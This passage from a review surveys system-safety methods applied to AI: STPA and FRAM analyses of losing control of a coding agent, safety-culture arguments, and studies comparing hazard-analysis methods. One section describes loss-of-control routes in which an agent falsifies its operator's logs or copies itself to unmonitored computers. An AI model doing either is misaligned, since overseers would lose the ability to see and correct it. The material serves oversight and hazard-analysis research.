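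- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessments and also requires companies to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. So outsiders might expect to be able to find out who is responsible.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap for four technical safeguards, including the list of commands the agent may run. The sources describe how each safeguard enforces its rules but not who writes or updates them. Code reviewers cannot make up for this, because they judge one change at a time. They might approve a hundred small, individually reasonable exceptions without anyone considering their combined effect.

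Carlucci and colleagues also report that the executive responsible for safety can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, while nobody has a matching power to reduce its use. The second claim goes further than their own evidence, because their table of control relationships gives the same executive decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, nobody is named as having the power to pause a model already in use when people lose confidence in it. That is still a serious gap, since the oversight team would need this power if it discovered a problem.

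These are all gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned every one of these duties internally. They also checked their derived requirements against outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They classed each requirement as met, violated or unknown, but do not report how many fell into each class. Combining several companies' documents may also have hidden some gaps, because a control described by only one company counts as present in the composite company, even if the others lack it.

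### How ordinary work can weaken safeguards

FRAM users look for trouble in work that is going normally. They begin by describing an activity as a set of functions, which are things that a person, an organisation or a machine does. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) gives each function up to six aspects and illustrates them with making instant noodles. The noodle examples in this table come from pouring the water and waiting. The last column applies the same aspects to checking the agent's code and adding it to the codebase.

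| Aspect | Meaning | Instant noodles | Checking the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | Boiling water covers the noodles | An engineer submits a pull request |
| Output | The result | Tender noodles | New code in the codebase |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The lid is half open | The automated tests are available |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A clock | Reviewers' time |
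| Control | What guides or regulates it | The instructions for filling the cup | Review rules and the monitor's risk score |
| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | Two to three minutes | Release deadlines |

Analysts link two functions when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. For example, opening the lid produces a half-open lid, which is a precondition for pouring. These links show how one function could affect another, though it may not always do so.

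The next step is to ask how each output varies. It may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The next person can use an acceptable output but has to adjust to it. Such variation usually causes no trouble, but sometimes several functions vary at once and amplify one another's variation. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with how small repeated pushes can build up a large swing.

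Hollnagel advises analysts to assume that technology varies little unless they have reason to think otherwise, that people vary quickly and widely, and that organisations vary slowly but widely. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the assumption about technology because a coding agent's work can vary as much as a person's, depending on the task and the wording of the request, and the agent produces it much faster. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM may need a new category for functions of this kind.

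Their model has four main functions: using the agent to develop software, generating the code, checking and integrating it, and monitoring the agent. Two background functions provide the infrastructure and the policies. They then asked what would happen if several functions were only just acceptable at the same time, and found four patterns.

**Safeguards can drift together.** The company's policies affect all four main functions. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave the review process unchanged while the number of pull requests grows. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, and all of them come from the same pressures, such as wanting to work faster and being tired of false alarms. Suppose the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 1 fault in 10. Together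 they miss 1 in 1,000. If each drifts to missing 1 in 5, together they miss 1 in 125. Each team sees its own misses double, but eight times as many faults get past all three. If the amount of code also doubles, sixteen times as many get past.

This pattern doesn't quite fit the model it came from. Carlucci and colleagues left reviewers' time out of their list of resources, saying it is always available, yet they expect a growing number of pull requests to compete for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention. An analyst inside a company should add reviewers' time to the list, since a shortage of it is one of the easier parts of the pattern to measure.

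**A new model can leave the safeguards out of date.** When the company upgrades its agent, the agent's abilities and behavior change at once, but the alert thresholds and review rules still suit the old version. Something similar happened at Moerdijk, where Shell relied on a test of an older catalyst. Carlucci and colleagues had already listed this mismatch as a hazard in their STPA, and they use FRAM to explain how a routine upgrade could cause it.

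**The agent's code can become the standard for judging the agent.** The agent reads the existing codebase before adding to it, and reviewers use the same code, tests and documentation to decide what looks normal. If the agent rewrote a random 5% of the codebase every month, it would have written 71% of the code after two years. If it habitually treats missing data as zero, it may also write tests that expect zero. Its later code will then pass those tests, and a reviewer who compares new code with old will see nothing unusual.

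**Reviewers can rely too much on the agent's explanation.** The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for confirmation of it and miss a fault that it does not mention. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They have not measured the effect, but a company could do so by planting known faults in some code, showing the explanation to only half of its reviewers, and comparing how many faults each half finds.

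Carlucci and colleagues also report discarding two patterns. One was a scenario about leaking data, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. These rejections suggest that they were checking the ideas the method produced.

The four surviving patterns are still hypotheses. Hollnagel designed FRAM to study work as people actually do it, which normally requires interviews or observation, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. To find out whether safeguards are drifting, a company would need to track figures over time, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of agent-written code per reviewer, and the delay between an alert and a response. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries of such figures and giving the details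 to an auditor in confidence.

FRAM also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent that works against its safeguards. The analysis would not cover an agent that did so deliberately, because its behaviour would not be ordinary variation. This is a large exclusion for a study of loss of control, since much of the concern about powerful AI is about systems that pursue their own goals.

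Carlucci and colleagues ran the three methods in parallel but recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. Their findings about policies show why this order might work. Using STECA, they found that no published source names anyone to keep the safeguards' rules up to date, and the drift pattern describes what could happen to a company where nobody updates them. An analyst who began with FRAM might notice the drift without knowing whose job it was to correct it.

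### Sepsis alarms, insulin pumps and storyboards

Agents are only one kind of AI system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three others, which they chose for their different techniques and uses:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis;
- a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and controls the pump without a person's approval;
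- generative models that turn text into images, which artists use to draw storyboards for videos.

For each system, Rismani and colleagues drew three control structures, covering different parts of its development and use. They learned about the storyboards from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. For the medical systems, they relied mainly on publications and a few specialists.

The sepsis alarm shows how a danger can arise outside the model, in the choice of data. The alarm is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. Rismani and colleagues point out that the team preparing the data could include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model might then look accurate in tests but warn doctors only about infections they already suspected, even though every calculation was correct.

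The same case shows that a control structure depends on hospital policy as well as on the technology. The alarm gives doctors feedback if they may ignore it, but partly controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same model can therefore have different places in the diagram at different hospitals.

Rismani and colleagues sorted the unsafe control actions into malfunctions, bad design decisions or misuse, and poor communication. A common scenario in all three cases was missing feedback between teams, for instance when developers train a model on data that another group collected years earlier for a different purpose. But malfunctions were the most common type. A malfunction such as a pump that cannot deliver enough insulin would also appear on an ordinary fault tree, so STPA's advantage in these cases was mostly in its findings about design and communication.

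The steps of STPA needed few changes, the main one being a wider range of losses. Besides injuries and poor performance, Rismani and colleagues counted losses of privacy, autonomy, creativity and diversity. They advised analysts to find such losses by checking existing lists of AI harms and consulting the people affected. These losses fit the definition of a loss but are harder to turn into constraints. Air traffic controllers can check whether two aircraft are far enough apart, while people may reasonably disagree about whether a set of storyboards is diverse enough.

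The other difficulty was deciding where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to include the parts they can control. Developers choose a model's data and architecture, but they do not directly control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. Rismani and colleagues therefore found it hard to draw a boundary around the model itself, and drew their boundaries around the work of collecting data, building the model and using it.

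They used their experience to write PHASE, a guide for analysts with no training in system safety, and revised it after four graduate students tried a draft. They acknowledge that STPA represents every relationship as command and feedback, which leaves out much of how colleagues cooperate and influence one another. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and nobody analysed the same systems with another method. The cases show that STPA can be applied to quite different kinds of AI, but they don't show that it finds more than the alternatives.

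### Later applications

Other researchers have since applied STPA to the most advanced AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), by Simon Mylius, treats AI agents as possible controllers alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. Carlucci and colleagues say they gave more attention to the loss of human control because Mylius's paper concentrated on the loss of a company's proprietary information. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which Fillingham also worked on, emphasises cases in which every part of a control loop works properly but surrounding conditions make a command unsafe.

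*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tools that safety engineers have begun to use for hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model that proposes hazards, the software that checks its output, and the engineer on call. The hazards include unlogged model requests, instructions that change between runs, and reports sent out while the checks still show errors. As in any STPA, each hazard leads to a constraint.

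Carlucci and colleagues used language models in all three of their analyses and reviewed the output by hand. They warn that using the models can skew which scenarios analysts consider. A person who checks 250 scenarios can remove the bad ones but may not notice that the model left out an important one.

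## What would the systems view change in AI safety work?

Carlucci and colleagues used systems methods to study how one company might lose control of a coding agent. In their 2022 posts on Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside had already applied systems thinking to the research field, asking which projects deserve support and who should work on them.

Researchers often ask how a project directly reduces a specific risk, and a good answer describes a short chain of events leading from the research to a safer AI system. Hendrycks and Woodside think the question is well meant but filters out work that helps indirectly. Quitting smoking, for example, is a good way to avoid cancer, even though smoking doesn't guarantee cancer and a smoker who gets it may have got it for another reason. Similarly, fewer children die as a country gets richer, although we can't always tell which children survived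 because of the extra wealth.

Statisticians can establish relationships like these with enough data, but AI researchers cannot gather that data on existential catastrophes, because the first one would also be the last. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommend starting with contributing factors that have mattered in other dangerous industries. Their list draws on Perrow, La Porte and Leveson, and includes regulation, competition, pressure to deliver quickly, the safety team's size and budget, and false alarms that lead people to ignore warnings. They cite Leveson's view that safety culture, the general attitude to safety in an organisation or field, is the most important factor to fix.

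In 2022 they thought that AI research had a poor safety culture, since many researchers dismissed talk of alignment. They wanted funders to offer well-defined problems, ways to measure progress, and prizes and grants for the work. They also wanted more leading researchers to take safety seriously, because very few people would decide how to develop the most advanced systems. They doubted that money alone would persuade these people and pointed out that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, had all kept university posts. Hinton has since left Google to speak openly about existential risk, and Bengio has chaired an international report on AI safety. It would be hard to show that efforts to improve the field's culture caused either change, and funders of such efforts will usually have this problem.

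Hendrycks and Woodside warn that research with indirect aims can drift into irrelevance. People who cared little about the original goal may join the project, and those who did care may become attached to a substitute that is easier to measure. Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers and grantmakers who are worried about existential risk to keep checking that the work is still relevant to it. A funder who took this advice would still ask how a project reduces risk, but would accept a longer and less certain answer and ask again before renewing the grant.

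A commenter on the posts asked how a company could afford a safety culture while its competitors spent everything on more capable AI, and who would enforce a common standard. Hendrycks and Woodside list competition among their factors but do not explain how to reduce it. The commenter also pointed out that other industries could learn from their accidents, while a misaligned AI might allow no second attempt. The posts advise making today's simpler systems safe and scaling them up carefully. But they also say that large systems behave differently from small ones, which limits how much anyone can learn this way.

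### Should researchers spread their bets?

Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that the field should support several approaches at once, as investors hold several assets, though individual researchers can still specialise. Another commenter called this a mistaken analogy. Investors diversify to reduce variance and accept a lower expected return. AI safety researchers want to make a catastrophe less likely, so a project that lowers the probability by less is a worse project, even if it reduces the portfolio's variance.

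A better argument for diversification depends on how the projects combine. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe requires both a technical method that works and companies willing to use it. Each has an independent 20% chance, and funders can either raise one chance by 40 percentage points or raise both by 20. Alternatively, suppose funders have the same options for two technical methods with the same chances, and either method would be enough.

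| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | No extra funding | All on one | Split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Either is enough | 36% | 68% | 64% |

Splitting the money between two safety measures is better if both are necessary and slightly worse if either is enough. Hendrycks and Woodside mostly have the first case in mind, since they expect safety factors to multiply together. Their argument therefore supports working on safety culture as well as technical methods, but gives less reason to fund many rival methods.

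The commenter thought that the answer also depends on returns to specialisation. Research is hard to do alone, so the first few people to join a subfield make one another more productive, while people who join later add less. AI safety was so small in 2022 that it was not obvious which stage a subfield had reached. If alignment work reduces risk only once it is mature, it may even be best to concentrate on the approach that fits the most likely path to advanced AI. The commenter still thought that trying a variety of approaches was probably worthwhile for the information it would provide.

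Hendrycks and Woodside criticize safety researchers for spending too much effort on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and neglecting other kinds of deep learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the early work looks less mistaken than it did in 2022. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of which approach will work best, including Hendrycks and Woodside's.

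In a comment, Effective Altruism Forum user philgoetz questioned whether anyone could apply nonlinear methods to a research community. The closest example philgoetz had seen was the epidemiological models used to predict the course of Covid-19. Such models also show that analysts can break a nonlinear system into parts, as long as they repeatedly calculate how the parts affect one another. According to philgoetz, the posts themselves used linear methods, because they divided a complex system into lists of separate factors.

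This criticism is fair. Hendrycks and Woodside mention feedback loops and butterfly effects, but the multiplication in the table is enough to justify their advice to work on several factors. They do not estimate how much a better safety culture would reduce the risk, so a funder who accepts their argument still has to guess how much to spend on improving that culture.

### Safety in the places that use AI

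Roel Dobbe, who works on AI and public policy at Delft University of Technology, is more concerned with the organisations that use AI than with the research field. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he takes seven lessons from Leveson and suggests a practical measure for each.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's suggestion |
|---|---|
| Reliable components do not guarantee safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including where the data comes from and how people use the output |
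| Chains of events leave out too much | Set constraints on the system and decide who enforces each one |
| Probability may not be the best way to describe risk | Write down what the controller must achieve, what it can change and observe, and how it models the process |
| Operators' errors depend on their surroundings | Let operators act in small steps, notice their mistakes and undo them |
| Reliable software can be unsafe | Include software suppliers and cloud services in the hazard analysis |
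| Systems migrate towards higher risk | Use audits, accident investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame gets in the way of safety | Agree in advance how to judge mistakes, who will judge them and how staff can appeal |

One of Dobbe's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used a system that classified people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health, and that they would then have seen the need for constraints, such as a proper way to challenge the system's classifications. An engineer could have reached the same conclusion by drawing a bow-tie diagram with a false accusation at the centre, but only after someone had recognised false accusations as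 a danger.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows why work on the model matters too. A Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a lorry crossing the highway. American investigators found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that its automated control system could not identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe suggests either making the vision system detect such lorries or allowing its use only where its errors cannot cause a crash. Better detection improves a component, and engineers can test it on thousands of recorded crossings before any driver relies on it.

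Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the same lessons to general-purpose AI. The brief responds to the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by Bengio, which defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. The report's definition of a system includes models, interfaces and filters but not the people who use them. Dobbe objects that a regulator who adopted these definitions would overlook measures such as training requirements, working rules and bans.

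The brief adds two examples to Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots receive updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Facial recognition can be very accurate and still do serious harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers derive safety requirements from a particular use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to specify its requirements in advance. Software also lacks the physical limits that once kept machines simple, so companies tend to patch a flawed design by adding more software. Dobbe wants hospitals, power companies and other safety-critical users to consider simpler models built for one task. He also wants regulators to go beyond product standards, and he criticises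 the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for dividing technical and non-technical measures between separate working groups.

The recommendation to use simpler models is plausible, but the 2022 chapter does little to support it. The Dutch risk classifier and Tesla's vision system were both built for narrow purposes, and both contributed to serious harm. A narrow purpose makes hazards easier to list, but it doesn't ensure that anyone lists them. Dobbe also goes too far in saying that nobody can make any claim about safety without specifying the context. If a harm requires an ability that a system lacks, this can rule out the harm in every context, as with capability thresholds. Dobbe admits that the flexibility of AI systems makes them difficult to analyse with system safety methods, but he suggests that this difficulty could help people decide when not to use AI.

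### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about misuse. Suppose someone asks a language model for an email telling an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The email is harmless if the attachment is a report, but part of a phishing attack if the attachment is malware. The model receives only the request for an email, so it could reliably refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

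Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations:

- Build most defences against misuse outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.
- Judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology.
- Use red teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since the answer to whether they can misuse a model is always yes.
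- Have outsiders lead the red teaming, because a developer who discovers a misuse that they cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing a dangerous model.

They also recommend monitoring accounts for misuse, since a company can learn much more from hundreds of requests than from one. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and a certain kind of request is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a criminal as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to a criminal is still about 0.01%. After 100, if each is independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and the chance is 58%. That might justify an investigation, although no single request would have justified a refusal. Companies can't monitor models this way when people download them and run them on their own computers.

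Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject work on models. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults who have not consented, but removed this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all nude images. A model does not need the context if a blanket refusal would block little legitimate use, and this is the difference between nude images and emails.

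The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept exceptions, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest and is mainly about how much of the effort should go into models.

One advantage of model-level work is that it is easier to test. A laboratory can put the same ten thousand requests to two versions of a model and count the harmful answers before releasing either, but a company can't repeat the same year with a better safety culture and compare the results. A safer model also protects all its users at once, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. But a test that is easy to run may measure the wrong thing.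 For example, a model could refuse every request that mentions phishing and still write phishing emails for anyone who leaves the word out.

The argument about context is also weaker for agents than it was for the chatbots of early 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has information about most of the fraud. An attacker could still hide the purpose by dividing the work among several accounts, so defences outside the model remain necessary. But developers now have more reason to train models to detect when a task is part of a harmful scheme.

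### When AI acts on its overseers

A commenter on Hendrycks and Woodside's posts asked whether a hierarchy of control like Leveson's still makes sense if the AI at the bottom is more capable than the people above it.

An essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, based on a 2026 conference talk, describes loss of control as a process that may include several breaches, each making the next easier. AI could interfere with how a company or regulator observes events, understands them, makes decisions or carries them out. An agent might falsify the logs that its operator relies on, or copy itself to a computer that the operator does not monitor. AI-assisted lobbying might influence a regulator's decisions, and propaganda might weaken the public's ability to demand better ones.

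The essay emphasizes the automation of AI research, which leaves fewer people who see what a laboratory is doing. Suppose that each employee on a project has a 5% chance of reporting serious wrongdoing, independently of the others. With 50 employees, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With five employees, it is 23%. An auditor who examined only the company's reporting policy would miss this drop, because the policy could stay the same.

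A laboratory that accepted this view would keep its logs where agents could not alter them, and would treat the loss of human observers as a drawback of automation. Regulators would need enough staff and foresight to keep up with the technology, and the ability to assess it without relying entirely on the companies' own accounts. The essay also encourages funders to support AI tools that could strengthen oversight, for example by tracing who produced a piece of content, protecting people from manipulation or helping governments anticipate problems.

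An analyst identified these loops as possible using a diagram, and the essay does not estimate how likely they are. Whether some of them start depends on the model. If an agent never falsifies logs or copies itself, two of the routes are closed, and a laboratory can test for both behaviours by giving the agent opportunities to misbehave. Finding neither behaviour would be useful evidence, although a capable agent might recognise the test. These tests could not rule out the loops that begin with people, such as a company using an obedient AI to lobby against its regulator.

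### Gradual catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* extends the idea of an unfolding process to society as a whole. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes a gradual route to irreversible collapse, in which smaller disruptions come before a triggering event. The decisive hypothesis, by contrast, describes existential catastrophe as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power.

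The smaller disruptions include familiar problems such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, discrimination and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as social or ethical risks and study them separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh counts Hendrycks and Mazeika among those who draw this distinction, even though they favour systems thinking. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, researchers in the two areas are partly studying the same problem at different stages.

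A simple model shows how modest harms could produce a large risk. Suppose a shock causes collapse if it is bigger than society's resilience, R, and the chance that a shock is that big is e^(−R). At R = 7, a shock has a 0.09% chance of causing collapse. Now suppose AI contributes to four separate problems, each of which lowers R by 1. Any one alone would raise the chance to 0.25%, which might not seem to justify much concern. All four together would raise it to 5%, about 55 times the original figure.

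It is hard to draw a useful bow-tie for this kind of catastrophe. An analyst could put the final collapse in the centre, but no barrier on the right could then restore what society had lost, because the collapse is by definition irrecoverable. The triggering event is also a poor choice, because it might be a modest shock that society would have survived ten years earlier. The analyst could instead choose a threshold of resilience, as for the company that slowly loses control of its code. Kasirzadeh suggests that setting such thresholds would take risk assessment, historical evidence, expert judgement and regular updating, but proposes no values.

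A regulator who took the accumulative hypothesis seriously would monitor trends in several areas and how they affect one another, instead of assessing each new model only for its ability to cause a sudden disaster. This would be difficult because resilience is hard to measure and depends on many things besides AI. But the regulator could act without predicting what would trigger a collapse. In the example, preventing any one of the four problems would reduce the chance of collapse from 5% to 1.8%, whether a safer model, a better email filter or a stronger institution prevented it.

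## Which methods find more hazards, and do analysts using them agree?

Hendrycks, Woodside and Dobbe recommend the systems view partly because they expect it to reveal dangers that older methods miss. Researchers have tested this on trains, ferries and chemical plants. Some compared how many hazards people found with each method, and others checked whether different people using the same method reached the same conclusions. Such agreement matters to any company that can afford only one team of analysts.

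### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each component can fail and work out the consequences. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software for train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Each group applied each method to a different system, so no method was used only by a strong group or only on an easy system. The students had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours to write a joint list of safety requirements.

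| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA was significantly more effective than fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), but significantly slower. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency by time alone, so they call the older methods more efficient. However, the groups reported slightly more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA, and about 45% more than with fault trees. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but liked STPA's diagrams and tables less. They most often rated its notation 3 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 5 for fault trees and FMEA.

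The results for effectiveness and time come from only nine reports, three for each method, because each group wrote one joint report. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also had no independent list of the requirements the software should meet. They divided the number of requirements in each report by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the total counts a requirement once for every group that reported it. If so, a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two, and a trivial requirement counted as much as a vital one.

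The share of types is harder to inflate, but STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller by that measure. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also took some of their categories from Leveson's book on STAMP, which may have favored STPA because she built it on STAMP. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

### The flaw behind a fire

A long list of hazards is not much use if it omits the one that causes an accident. A 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson calls the most scientific comparison of its kind, used a real accident at a fertilizer plant to check for such omissions. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined its carbon dioxide removal system, which had both automatic and human controls. The team used HAZOP, a method in which analysts search for deviations from intended operation, such as a pipe with no flow. The team produced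 436 actions, but none covered the need to cut off the seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

A second team then analysed the same system with STPA. According to Leveson, its members knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. They identified the flaw and recommended measures that would have prevented the accident. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. Both teams had experts with more than ten years' experience of their method, whereas the participants in the Stuttgart experiment were beginners.

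This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious flaw that a careful HAZOP has missed, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, because it is a single case. The account also comes from Leveson, who developed STPA. The STPA team could question people about the plant, and Leveson does not say whether those people knew about the fire. Someone who knew that the seal gas had contributed to an accident might answer questions about it more fully, even while trying to be fair.

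The choice of plant is a bigger problem. When a HAZOP team finds a flaw, the company can repair it before anyone gets hurt, so the flaws that cause accidents are mostly ones HAZOP missed. A study that begins with such an accident can show that STPA finds flaws HAZOP missed, but it can't show the reverse. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to apply both methods to plants they chose without knowing what either would miss. Leveson also gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations, so we can't tell how many unnecessary changes the plant would have made to prevent this fire.

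The two studies differ on how long STPA takes. It was the slowest method at Stuttgart, but the fertilizer team using it finished sooner than the other teams. STAMP was also the slowest method in Underwood and Waterson's study of the Grayrigg derailment. Experience may explain some of the difference. Leveson says STPA has cost less than standard methods in other industries, particularly once people have had practice, but that nobody has yet properly compared its cost with HAZOP's.

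### STPA against bow-ties

Outperforming HAZOP does not settle whether a method is better than bow-ties. Leveson considers HAZOP the broader of the two, because its users look for deviations as well as failures, but people use bow-ties to see which barriers protect them as well as to discover hazards.

*Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) compares the two methods on an automatic system that manages water quality in a small hydroponics installation. The bow-tie had 22 preventive barriers and seven recovery barriers. With STPA, the researchers identified 204 causal factors and used them to devise 94 countermeasures.

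These counts do not show that STPA was seven times as productive, because a causal factor is a way for something to go wrong, while a barrier is a way to stop it. The 94 countermeasures are a closer match for the 29 barriers, but they included information for users, which Johnson and colleagues would not count as a barrier. Bow-tie specialists also deliberately keep the number of barriers low. Better evidence for STPA is that several hazards it identified had no visible connection with any barrier on the bow-tie. The bow-tie, however, made clear which measures would prevent an accident and which would help afterwards. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop for STAMP users and covers one small system.

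*Comparative Study of STPA and Bowtie Methods* (Benhamlaoui, Rouainia and colleagues, 2020) applied both methods to a pipeline in Algeria carrying condensate, a liquid that comes from natural gas. It concluded that the methods complement each other and that using both may give a more complete list of hazards. That is plausible, but any two methods with different results will find more together than either does alone. A company that can afford only one still needs to know which hazards that method would miss.

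### Do analysts agree?

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two used STAMP and two used Rasmussen's AcciMap. The causal factors in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between STAMP and AcciMap analyses was as low as 8%.

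STAMP gives analysts more detailed instructions, which Filho and colleagues think made its results more consistent. However, each of the first two percentages describes a single pair of studies, so two unusually similar teams could have produced the higher one. The 8% is more troubling because, although some of the gap may come from how the methods divide up and describe causes, a government that commissioned one analysis would still have received a very different list from the other method.

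*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a larger and more direct test of agreement. Thirty people working in safety or related fields analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona that killed a pedestrian and involved an automated Uber test car. They used AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet, which is based on a network of tasks. After training and a practice analysis of the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, they spent an hour on each method. They repeated the whole process four weeks later.

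Agreement of this kind is easy to exaggerate, because analysts agree about all the things that neither of them mentions. Suppose two people draw links between 37 causes, which gives 666 possible pairs. Each draws 40 links, and 12 of these are the same. They agree about 610 of the 666 pairs, or 92%, even though they share fewer than a third of their links. The researchers therefore used a correlation,

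(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)),

where a is the number of links that both people drew, b and c are the numbers that only one of them drew, and d is the number that neither drew. Here a = 12, b = c = 28 and d = 598, so the correlation is 0.26. Perfect agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0.

| Typical correlation | With the same person's earlier analysis | With other people's analyses |
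|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

All of these values are well below 0.8, the level the researchers count as strong. Analysts were especially inconsistent in drawing links between causes in AcciMap. On average, only 36% of the links in an analyst's second analysis had appeared in their first. This result is awkward for supporters of the systems view, because that view emphasises interactions.

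CAST users agreed with one another significantly more than users of the other methods did. But agreement between people was measured for only ten of the participants, chosen for their experience, and the tasks were not equally hard. CAST users sorted 17 causes using a finished control structure, while AcciMap users had 37 causes and had to draw the links themselves. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if people had drawn their own control structures. They also supplied the causes for all three methods, so the experiment measured how consistently people sort causes, not whether they would find the same ones. Few of the participants had much experience with the methods, and more training might improve the results.

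The same paper summarises a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about causes higher in the organisation, which systems theorists most often accuse other investigators of missing.

Analysts can agree and still be wrong, as everyone at Moerdijk did in thinking ethylbenzene was harmless. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, therefore compared people's results from AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet with an expert analysis. The three methods had similar, moderate scores, which Hulme and colleagues judged unsatisfactory. In a similar test of methods for predicting risks, STPA and two other systems methods showed weak to moderate reliability and validity. People identified the most risks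 with STPA, but it was not significantly more reliable or valid than the others.

A company could respond to this disagreement by hiring several teams and combining their lists. Suppose a system has 50 real hazards. Each team independently finds 40% of them and also reports ten false ones that no other team reports. One team would report 20 real hazards and ten false ones, while three teams together would report about 39 real hazards and 30 false ones. Hiring the extra teams may be worthwhile if false hazards cost little to check, but a company that acts on every item could spend a lot of money on measures it does not need.

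### Do users of older methods agree any better?

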